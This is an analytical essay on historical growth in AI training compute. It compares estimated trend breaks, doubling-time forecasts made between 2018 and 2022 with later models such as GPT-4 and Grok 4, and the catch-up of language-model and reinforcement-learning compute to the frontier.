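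| 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind, StarCraft II) | 1.1e23 | 13 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI, language) | 3.1e23 | 2.8 |

AlphaGo Fan, the version that played in October 2015, used only 1.3 times as much training compute as a Google language model from ten months earlier. The largest jump came in 2014, before the supposed start of the new era, and the next came in 2016, with a translation system. Because record training compute rises unevenly, an analyst who looks for a jump can find several.

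AlphaGo Zero is no longer exceptional in this list either. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues cited a comparison that put GPT-3 at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, which implies about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. As late as April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You) presented 81 models above 1e23 FLOP, "from AlphaGo to Gemini". It called any model above that threshold "large-scale", whatever its date. The current list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5e20 FLOP, about 1/300 of the older figure, and AlphaGo Master 3.4e20 FLOP.

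Epoch AI does not explain the change alongside the list. The new figures probably leave out the simulated games from which these systems learned, although generating those games took most of the computation. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, is now listed at only 1.1e20 FLOP, although Epoch AI's hardware data list 5,064 chips for it. That is about 2e16 operations per chip, which an AI chip of 2017 could do in a few minutes. Under the usual definition of training compute the games should count, and including them gives the frontier two giant outliers in 2017 instead of none. The same question of what to count arises for reasoning models, which also learn from attempts they generate during training.

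### A single trend that slowed

Sevilla and colleagues also considered a simpler reading, in which all models belong to one trend that slowed after 2017. Their fitted doubling time was 3.7 months (interval 2.8 to 6.2) for 31 models of all sizes from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, and 4.5 months (interval 3.3 to 7.1) for 62 later models. The intervals overlap so much that these fits are weak evidence of any slowdown.

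The doubling time over the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than in either part. This is possible only because the trend line drops from 1e21 to 5e19 FLOP where the two parts meet. The drop is probably there because a few very high points near the end of the first part, including the AlphaGo systems, tilt its line upwards.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends to one because forecasts from a single fast trend had failed after 2017 and because they believed companies' budgets had changed abruptly. The failed forecasts are evidence against a single trend that kept its old speed, but not against one whose speed changed. Sevilla and colleagues also drew their two trends in 2022, when they could already see the later models.

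### Willingness to pay

The budget argument is that, from 2016, companies were ready to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have predicted. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They suggest that publicity may have justified the first two, while OpenAI could hope to earn back the cost of GPT-3 by selling access to it. Without inside knowledge, they could not tell whether such projects were a different category or continued a trend.

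Each estimate is lower than the one before. If the estimates are even roughly right, these models look more like a few extravagant projects at DeepMind than a lasting class of models with ever larger budgets.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later produced better cost data. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, they estimated the cost of hardware and energy for the final training runs of 41 frontier models. They spread the price of the chips over the chips' useful life and charged each run for its share. The cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

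This confirms that companies kept raising their budgets, but it cannot show a jump in 2015. Cottier and colleagues began their data in October 2015 because Sevilla and colleagues had dated the large-scale era from then, so they had no earlier models for comparison. Spending at the frontier also did not grow unusually fast after that date. Epoch AI estimated that spending on systems of all sizes had grown about threefold a year since 2009. Steadily rising budgets would produce a steep line, but a separate, higher line would require a sudden increase at some companies and not at others.

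### The slowdown around 2018

When Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024, it replaced the Z-score with the running top ten. Whether a model passed the old test depended on its neighbours, so adding a batch of small models to the database could turn a medium-sized one into a "large" one. For the top ten, Epoch AI compared a single exponential with two kinds of broken line, once without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and once with them:

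| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Shape | BIC relative to single exponential | Growth per year after the break | Error on hidden models (single exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Slope change | −21 | 4.2× | 0.51 (0.53) |
| Left out | Jump with slope change | −19 | 4.8× | 0.54 (0.53) |
| Included | Slope change | −38 | 3.3× | 0.63 (0.74) |
| Included | Jump with slope change | −44 | 4.4× | 0.60 (0.74) |

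Epoch AI prefers the first row, in which growth slows to 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). The best estimate for the date of the break is January 2018 (interval October 2016 to August 2019). Frontier compute had been growing faster before then, and the estimate from only the models released before June 2020 is 6.9-fold a year. Epoch AI left out the two AlphaGo systems because they are unusual examples of modern machine learning and make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. With them included, the slope change gives growth of 3.3-fold a year after the break (2.8 to 4.1).

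By BIC, the evidence for a break is strong in all four rows, and each broken line beat the single exponential in all of Epoch AI's resamples. The error on hidden models is weaker evidence. Without the two AlphaGo systems, a slope change reduces it only from 0.53 to 0.51, and a jump slightly increases it. Those two systems also account for much of the apparent strength of the evidence, since including them moves the BIC difference for a slope change from −21 to −38. With them included, the line with a jump has the lowest BIC, and growth after the jump is 4.4-fold, so even then 3.3-fold is not the best-supported figure.

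Epoch AI checked whether the result depended on the size of the top group. For every size from five to twenty, a line with a jump lowered BIC by at least 37, so the choice of ten matters little. The check didn't test the more important choice of whether to include the outliers. It probably included the AlphaGo systems, because its result for the top ten, −40, is close to the figure with them and far from the figure without them.

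*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had already found a similar slowdown. Lohn kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute, and a line with a bend fit them better than a straight one by 32 points of BIC. He used Epoch AI's data, so this is not independent confirmation. The 10% cutoff is also very sensitive to outliers. If AlphaGo Zero used about 2e23 FLOP, the cutoff would have excluded every later model below 2e22, including almost everything from 2018 and most of 2019. The line would then be nearly flat from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3.

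Lohn attributed the slowdown to rising costs and diminishing returns. By his reading of OpenAI's results, raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted a model's success rate on a set of programming problems from about 64% to 74%, and a trillion dollars would raise it only to about 91%. He concluded that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more, and noted that OpenAI claimed not to be training GPT-5 at the time. His explanation would have led a forecaster to expect a further slowdown, which did not come. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had about 24 times the training compute of GPT-4, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year.

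### The compute-overhang explanation

Epoch AI suggests a different cause. In the early 2010s, most deep learning experiments used much less computing power than was available, a gap known as a "compute overhang". Once developers realised that larger networks worked better, they could use this spare capacity to scale up quickly with small but fast-growing groups of GPUs. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, the spare capacity ran out. Developers then needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take time and money to build, so growth slowed to the pace at which they could get them.

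Some of the data fit this account. The record stayed just below 1e22 FLOP for three years, at 6.6e21 in September 2016 and 8.7e21 in August 2019. Epoch AI's hardware data include a Google language model from 2007 that used 1,500 processors, while a leading image-recognition network in 2011 used four, so deep learning had room to expand. Growth in the number of chips used in the largest runs also slowed. It was about 2.7-fold a year from those four chips in 2011 to the 800 of a Google system in November 2016, and about 1.5-fold a year from then to the 16,384 of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. A fall of that size would be enough to explain the whole slowdown in compute, but the size depends on the start and end points chosen. AlphaZero's 5,064 chips in 2017, for example, are far above a smooth line between the Google system and Llama.

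The overhang explanation fits what happened after 2019 less well. The record rose about 36-fold between August 2019 and GPT-3's release in May 2020, but it should have climbed gradually past 1e22 FLOP if the need to build dedicated clusters had set a slower pace. This looks like a pause followed by a burst, and a straight line fitted through both would make them look like a moderate slowdown. Epoch AI calls the overhang "one plausible story" and says it is not confident in it. A direct test would need data on how much computing power developers could have used before 2018, which Epoch AI does not have.

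### Whether the new rate settled

The separate trend proposed in 2022 for very large models did not forecast later models well. It started at about 8e23 FLOP in early 2022 and grew 2.3-fold a year, which projects to 2e24 by March 2023 and 1.4e25 by July 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about ten times the projected compute, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 35 times. Both were the largest models of their time and should lie above an average line, but the gap grew between them, so the trend's slope was too low.

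The slower frontier rate from the 2024 analysis has been more accurate. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model in that analysis, had an estimated 5.0e25 FLOP in December 2023. Growth of 4.2-fold a year from there gives 4.9e26 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 at 5.0e26. The match is this close partly by luck. Such estimates are normally uncertain by a factor of two, and annual growth of 3.3-fold (giving 3.3e26) or 5.3-fold (7.1e26) would also have fallen within that range of Grok 4. The 6.9-fold rate from before mid-2020 would have given 1.1e27, just outside it.

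Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so the test has not been extended to a larger model. At a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, the largest run would reach nearly 4e27 FLOP by December 2026. Such a run could exist without a public estimate, because developers disclose so little about their newest models. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

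A fairly stable growth rate of four- to fivefold a year therefore emerged, and a forecaster could have used it from about 2020 onward without knowing what had happened in 2015 or 2018. Analysts agree less about the break itself. One who counts all notable models sees no clear change of pace after 2010, one who counts the ten largest sees a slowdown around 2018, and one who separates models by Z-score sees a new era from late 2015. More data of the same kind may not resolve this. Expensive models can now enter Epoch AI's list of notable models on cost alone, so the ordinary models that Sevilla and colleagues wanted to compare with the very large ones are becoming harder to find in it.

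## Forecasts made soon after the early breaks

Between 2018 and 2022, analysts studying much the same AI systems estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months (11.5-fold growth a year), every two years or more (less than 1.5-fold) and every 9.9 months (2.3-fold). The rate that has held up since is four- to fivefold a year. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both released in 2023, show how far off each early estimate was.

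### The 3.4-month doubling time

The first estimate came in May 2018, when Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI plotted 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. The earliest was AlexNet and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from the end of 2017. Their estimates for individual systems were careful, but they gave no interval for the doubling time. For AlexNet, they counted operations and also worked from chip time, assuming 33% utilisation, and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64e19 FLOP).

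They wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last, but that nobody should be confident it would stop soon. Hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Most neural-network computation still went into running models, so companies had chips they could redirect to training. With enough economic incentive, they wrote, the trend might last "several more years".

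Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a firmer forecast a month later. In his written *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, he said, "We expect this trend to continue." He also made the much weaker claim that compute would increase substantially every year for at least five years. The largest training run grew about 100-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, a period of a little over five years, while the trend would have required growth of about 500,000-fold.

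*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long anyone could afford such growth. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that costs on the trend would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1% of GDP could do so for five to six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years. Carey presented these figures as upper bounds on how long the trend could last. The largest runs fell behind the trend much earlier, while they still cost around $10 million, so the budget limit does little to explain why they did.

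### A stall and a cost ceiling

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the largest training run had less than doubled in three years, after about ten doublings in the previous three. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, that ratio implies a doubling time of more than four years, though Sevilla and colleagues summarise the finding as more than two. Lyzhov claimed only that OpenAI's trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it, and that returning to the trend would take a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. He didn't predict that the stall would continue.

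The evidence for the stall came from a few uncertain estimates. In the comments on Lyzhov's post, one reader pointed to an earlier figure of 2.4e24 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which would have put the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov's own figure was 2.0e23. Another reader lowered it to 6e22 because Lyzhov had confused Google's AI chips with the boards that carry them. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. Much of the disagreement arose because a DeepMind blog post left it unclear whether each of about 600 agents had trained for the full 14 days or only some of them.

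AlphaGo Zero is an even bigger problem for the comparison. Epoch AI's current list puts it at 6.5e20 FLOP, which means GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute, not 1.5 times. The list still shows a pause, but it runs from 2016 to 2019, and GPT-3 was part of the burst that ended it. One of Lyzhov's readers passed on a suggestion that supply disruptions were partly to blame for the slowdown and that it might be temporary, which it was.

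Lohn and Musser (2022), in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, extended the 3.4-month doubling trend to show that it could not last. They priced compute at $450 per petaflop/s-day, based on the advertised rate for Google's chips running at full speed. At that price, a run on the trend would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, and as much as the whole of US GDP in June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would reach US GDP in May 2027. Chip supply was also a limit, since by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not done so already.

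That was correct, and the trend had already broken. Lohn and Musser's own figures don't support their claim that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. By their trend line, the largest model at GPT-3's release should have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 used about 3,600. They also report a 600,000-fold increase from AlexNet to GPT-3, which works out to a doubling time of 4.8 months.

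Lohn and Musser did not propose a new growth rate. They expected growth to slow gradually, and AI progress to depend more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. But Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, used about 1,600 times as much compute. Their cost argument rules out compute growing elevenfold a year for long, but it doesn't show whether growth would slow to twofold or fivefold a year, because either would have been affordable for years.

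Their only estimate for GPT-4, that it would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days (3.9e25 FLOP), was surprisingly close, within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later figure of 2.1e25. They assumed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and applied an OpenAI formula for the minimum compute a model of a given size needs. They didn't extrapolate a trend or give a date. The parameter assumption was probably far off. Lohn later estimated from GPT-4's reported cost of $100 million that it had between 369 and 520 billion parameters if it was a single network, but thought it more likely combined several smaller ones.

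### Two rates from one dataset

Sevilla and colleagues had two doubling times to choose from, 9.9 months for very large models and 5.7 months for ordinary ones. They made no forecast from the slower rate, and when the same group did project the largest runs, it used the faster one. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) starts from a doubling time of about six months and assumes that growth will slow towards Moore's law, with most of the slowdown coming 8 to 18 years later. Its central figure for the largest run in 2025 was 7.9e25 FLOP, with a range from 2.1e25 to 1.4e26. Epoch AI labelled these figures "projections, not predictions". Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP, roughly six times the central figure. If the projection was for the start of the year, adding half a year's growth would reduce the gap to about threefold, but Grok 4 would still be above the range.

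### The test on GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5e25. The table projects each early growth rate forward from a model or trend line of the time and compares the results with these estimates. It uses the two-year rate to represent Lyzhov's stall, which favors that forecast because a stall would mean slower growth.

| Doubling time | Starting point | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) |
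|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, 2e23 FLOP (October 2017) | 5,000× too high | 13,000× too high |
| 3.4 months | Lohn and Musser's trend line, 1.7e24 FLOP (May 2020) | 80× too high | 190× too high |
| 3.4 months | GPT-3, 3.1e23 FLOP (May 2020) | 14× too high | 34× too high |
| 24 months | GPT-3 | 26× too low | 48× too low |
| 9.9 months | GPT-3 | 6× too low | 8× too low |
| 5.7 months | GPT-3 | 1.2× too low | 1.1× too high |

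Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero with a 3.4-month doubling time predicts about 1e29 FLOP for GPT-4. Extrapolating from GPT-3 with a 9.9-month doubling time predicts about 3e24 FLOP, and even a 7.7-month doubling time, the fast end of that estimate's interval, gives only 6e24.

The starting point matters about as much as the rate. The first two rows use the same doubling time but differ by a factor of about 70, because AlphaGo Zero used over 50 times as much compute as the trend line implied for October 2017. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero instead of GPT-3 at the 9.9-month rate gives 1.9e25 for GPT-4, which is almost exactly right because the unusually high starting point offsets a slope that is too low. Someone who checked only that forecast would have wrongly concluded that the slope was correct.

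Only the forecast in the last row succeeded. Sevilla and colleagues published the 5.7-month figure in February 2022, a year before GPT-4, so neither 2023 model could have influenced it. They used twelve years of data, about twice as many as were used for the 3.4-month or the 9.9-month figure. Part of the accuracy is luck, since the 95% interval for the doubling time (4.3 to 9.0 months) gives a range of 4e24 to 7e25 for GPT-4. Applying a rate measured on ordinary models to the largest model of 2020 also took some judgement.

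Epoch AI's later figure of four- to fivefold growth a year is nearly the same rate. It fits both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, for which it gives 4e25 to 8e25 when extrapolated from GPT-3, but Epoch AI had both models in its data when it estimated the rate. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to choose between the 3.2-fold annual growth of notable models and the 6.9-fold growth of frontier models. The two rates give 8e24 and 7e25 for GPT-4. For Gemini Ultra, nine months later, they give 1.9e25 and 2.8e26, a fifteenfold range. Epoch AI calls this reasonably consistent with the two models, which is true, but a range that wide would be consistent with many other outcomes too.

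### Why the early slopes were wrong

The period OpenAI covered was a bigger problem for its estimate than its small sample. Sevilla and colleagues fitted 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI, from the same period, September 2012 to December 2017, and found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. When they extended the period to February 2022, using the same dataset and methods, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

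The largest runs alone show how much the end date affects the estimated doubling time. From AlexNet to Google's translation system GNMT in September 2016, compute doubled every 3.5 months. Extending the period to AlphaGo Zero a year later (at the older estimate of its compute) gives 3.2 months. An analyst who left out the AlphaGo systems and stopped in August 2019, just before the next burst, would have found 5.8 months. The figure is 4.8 months measured to GPT-3 and 4.9 measured to GPT-4. It hardly changed between them, despite three more years and a 70-fold larger model, because the record was already long.

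These figures also suggest that OpenAI's measurement was roughly right for the period it covered. Growth up to 2016 was that fast, even without AlphaGo Zero, and then it slowed. Better statistics in 2018 could have put a wide interval around the 3.4-month doubling time but could not have detected a slowdown that had barely begun. Sevilla and colleagues' interval for the same years runs from about 4-fold to 20-fold growth a year.

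Outliers also distorted the estimates, and their effect depended on where they fell. An unusually large model in the middle of a period raises the whole fitted line, while one near either end tilts it. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero steepened OpenAI's slope because they came at the end of its period, but they flattened the slope that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to large models because they came early in that period. Lyzhov's comparison is even more sensitive to outliers because its rate comes from only two models, the first of which is AlphaGo Zero. Unusually small models can tilt a line too. OpenAI's chart includes DQN, an early system for playing Atari games that used about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute, and a point that low near the start of a period makes later growth look steeper.

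Sevilla and colleagues prefer another explanation, that OpenAI fitted one line to two groups of models. The very large models appeared towards the end of the period and made the line steeper. Without them, the doubling time for 2012 to 2017 rises from 3.7 to 4.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues write that either separating the two groups or using a longer period is enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's result, but their point estimates suggest that each explains about half. Growth falls from 0.98 to 0.80 orders of magnitude a year when the large models are removed, and to 0.63 when the period is also extended. The interval for the doubling time without the large models (3.2 to 7.8 months) is wide enough to allow either reading, and the separation depends on a classification that Sevilla and colleagues doubted.

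The break of about 2010 still holds up, since even the 9.9-month doubling time is less than half the 21.3 months measured for the period before it. But among estimates of the new slope based on roughly three to six years of data, some were far too steep and others far too shallow.

Such errors can cancel the benefit of knowing about a break. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2017 had ignored deep learning's effect on compute and extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero at the pre-2010 rate. The forecast for GPT-4's compute would have been 13 times too low, which is much closer than the forecast from the same point using the 3.4-month doubling time, which is 5,000 times too high. The new rate does better if the forecast starts from the trend line's level in October 2017, about 3e21 FLOP. It is then 80 times too high, while the old rate is nearly 900 times too low.

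## Catch-up growth: language models until 2020 and reinforcement learning since 2024

Catch-up growth in the compute used for one kind of AI system, or for one stage of training, has to slow once that compute reaches the frontier, meaning the largest training runs of any kind. Simple arithmetic gives a rough date for the slowdown. Language models caught up by about 2020. The compute that developers use for reinforcement learning in reasoning models began a similar climb in 2024, and in May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that it would reach the frontier by about 2026.

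### The meeting time

Suppose that the frontier starts out G times as large as the category. The category grows by a factor a each year, and the frontier by a smaller factor b. After t years the gap has shrunk to G × (b/a)^t. The category arrives when this equals 1, which gives

t = ln G / ln(a/b)

After that, the category can grow only b-fold a year. On a chart of the category alone, catching up with the frontier looks like a slowdown, even though the frontier is growing as fast as before.

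Errors in the estimated gap change the catch-up time only slightly, because the formula uses the gap's logarithm. If the gap is 100-fold and the frontier grows fourfold a year, a category growing tenfold a year catches up in five years, and doubling the gap adds only nine months. Errors in the growth rate matter more. At eightfold a year, the category needs 6.6 years. The formula also assumes that developers want to scale the category all the way to the frontier, but they may stop earlier if more compute stops bringing gains.

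### Language models reach the frontier

Epoch AI's 2024 review found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024 (90% interval 7.4 to 12.2), compared with about fourfold for notable models of all kinds. The period starts when Google researchers published the network design behind nearly all later language models.

Training compute for the ten largest language models has grown more slowly since about June 2020 (90% interval April 2019 to December 2021), at 5.0-fold a year (3.1 to 7.3). A single exponential gives growth of 10-fold a year, but a fit with a slope change lowers BIC by 15, does better in 98% of resamples and cuts the average squared error on held-out models from 0.51 to 0.42. The evidence for this slowdown is stronger than for the one among all frontier models around 2018, where a slope change hardly reduced the error on held-out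 models.

GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and used nearly three times as much compute as the largest earlier run in Epoch AI's current list, Google's chatbot Meena from January 2020. Leading language models were then at the frontier and could no longer grow faster than it. If a single trend line averages 10-fold growth a year and the later part grew fivefold a year, the earlier part must have grown very roughly 25-fold a year. At that rate, while the frontier grew 4.2-fold a year, language models would have closed a gap of about 200-fold in three years.

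A new kind of language model caught up, rather than the language field as a whole. Google's translation system GNMT had already held the overall record in 2016 and 2017, but it predates the June 2017 starting point, which Epoch AI chose because earlier data are scarce. The late start may also exaggerate the early growth, because if the ranking ignores earlier models, the first ten language models after that date count among the ten largest however small they were.

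The bend doesn't appear across all notable language models, where adding a slope change to the fit raises BIC by 10. That is compatible with catch-up, since only models at the frontier have to slow down. But it means that the most obvious trend line was the wrong one to extend. Growth of 9.5-fold a year from GPT-3 gives 3e28 FLOP for July 2025, about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. Fivefold annual growth gives 1.2e27 FLOP, 2.3 times the estimate. Even with no sign of a slowdown in the data, a forecaster in mid-2020 could have avoided the larger error by noticing that language models had finished catching up.

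### Why fivefold growth has lasted

Epoch AI's latest estimate of fivefold annual growth covers the five largest language models and a total increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growth at that rate would take 5.7 years to produce such an increase, so the trend is probably based on models up to about the end of 2025 and provides little evidence about 2026.

Steadily rising budgets account for the rate. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute.

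The supply of chips would have made much faster growth hard. Transformer's autumn 2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of the company's chips for three months when it needed them for experiments and for serving users. Josh You also estimated that training a model 100 times larger every two years would require a tenfold annual increase in capacity, which is unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about a fivefold annual increase, which might be feasible.

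Even fivefold growth outpaces supply. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest runs can grow faster than supply if they last longer or if their developers take a larger share of the world's chips. Developers have some room to increase their share. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But by the same catch-up formula, a developer with an eighth of the world's capacity that doubled its share every year would own all of it after three years.

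### The limit on run length

Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) among 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later.

Suppose that the release date is fixed and that each year of waiting multiplies what a day of training achieves by a factor q. A run of L years must start L years before release, so its total achievement is proportional to

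L × q^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln q. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware at a given price improves 1.35-fold, so q is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, runs reach their limit in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

If training runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Faster progress in methods would lower the limit on run length. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, a run should last less than six months.

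### Reinforcement learning from o1 to o3

Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining used most of the compute in older models, and RL initially used very little.

The May 2025 forecast, in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, based its growth rate on a single comparison between two models. An OpenAI chart plotted scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute, and showed o3 using ten times as much as o1, which had come out four months earlier. OpenAI didn't say which compute the chart measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 with 1/10,000 of o3's compute already scored about 25%, which a model with so little total training compute could hardly have done.

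Epoch AI had to judge the size of the gap from other companies' models. It estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as capable as o1, used 6e23 FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used for pretraining. RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 1e23 FLOP and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 1e20, but both models were first trained on examples written by other reasoning models, so they are poor guides to models that advanced the frontier. The largest training runs exceeded 1e26 FLOP, roughly 170 times the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1.

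Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year. If the gap is 100-fold and the frontier grows fourfold a year, the gap shrinks 250-fold a year and closes in ln 100 / ln 250 = 0.83 years, or ten months. The table shows the results for other gaps and growth rates.

| RL compute grows tenfold every | Gap of 10× | Gap of 100× | Gap of 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |
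| 4 months | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 5 months | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Epoch AI assumed tenfold growth every three to five months and expected convergence "by 2026". The unknown size of the gap had little effect on this forecast, since even the slowest case in the table ends in January 2027. It was less certain that developers could keep up the pace. Epoch AI warned that they might run short of suitable training problems, and that skills learned from mathematics and programming might not carry over to less clear-cut tasks.

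Other companies did increase their RL compute this fast, at least for a while. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, released about five months earlier. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports a 20-fold increase over the company's previous coding model within a few months. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* infers another tenfold increase between o3 and GPT-5, but only from how many fewer tokens GPT-5 needed to match o3's scores.

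### How large the runs had become by 2026

In the simplest sense, RL has caught up when it uses as much compute as pretraining. Few developers publish enough information to check whether it has. Besides the developers' own announcements, the evidence includes a newsletter, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), and a Xiaomi technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

| Model | Date | RL as a multiple of pretraining | Basis |
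|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.2 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 1 | xAI's launch chart, as read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 | by February 2026 | more than 1 (all post-training) | Statement by Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 5.7 (all post-training) | 85% share reported by Handy AI |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | 0.06 to 0.29, by cost | Calculated from *MiMo-V2.6* |

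Grok 4 is the only model in the table from the compute frontier, and it supports Epoch AI's forecast. But its figure is uncertain, because the equal bars for RL and pretraining on xAI's chart may not represent equal numbers of operations. Much of RL's running time goes to generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining. If xAI's chart measured chip time, Grok 4's RL probably used only about half as many operations as its pretraining.

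Cursor's ratios are high partly because another company did the initial pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and could put its own budget into later training. That budget included some further pretraining, so 5.7 is too high for RL alone. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announces a much larger model, trained from scratch rather than built on another company's model, with ten times as much total compute.

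Xiaomi's model is the best documented, and its RL was still far smaller than its pretraining. The company spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Pretraining covered 30 trillion tokens with 42 billion active parameters, or about 7.6e24 FLOP by the usual rule, which would cost between $9 million and $43 million at Epoch AI's assumed chip prices and utilisation. According to the company, generating attempts took 44% of the RL cost, updating the model another 44% and grading the attempts 13%. Counting only the updates would therefore more than halve the total, much as leaving out simulated games probably shrank the figure for AlphaGo Zero.

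OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published comparable figures. Ord thought in October 2025 that they had not reached parity but were "probably not far off". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP in training. If that includes RL, the RL runs for those models used less than a fifth as much compute as all of Grok 4's training. Less directly, Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of most researchers' reach, as pretraining did in early 2023. The forecast seems to have come true at xAI, months early, but there is too little evidence to say whether it did at the three leading developers.

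RL's growth may slow before its compute matches that of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then applied RL on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a highly simplified mathematical setting, that the best share first rises and then falls, with pretraining always taking the most. Neither result can safely be applied to frontier models. But the exact share hardly affects when growth slows. If RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year, a slowdown at a third of the total instead of half would come only six or seven weeks earlier.

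### Whether the reasoning speed-up is temporary

If RL compute grew so fast only because it started so low, the capability gains from it should slow down too. Ord bases this argument on the cost of training. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by 9%. The same increase raises the total by 82% when RL starts at 10% of pretraining, and multiplies it by 5.5 when the two start equal. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had scaled up RL about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, but another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by about a million.

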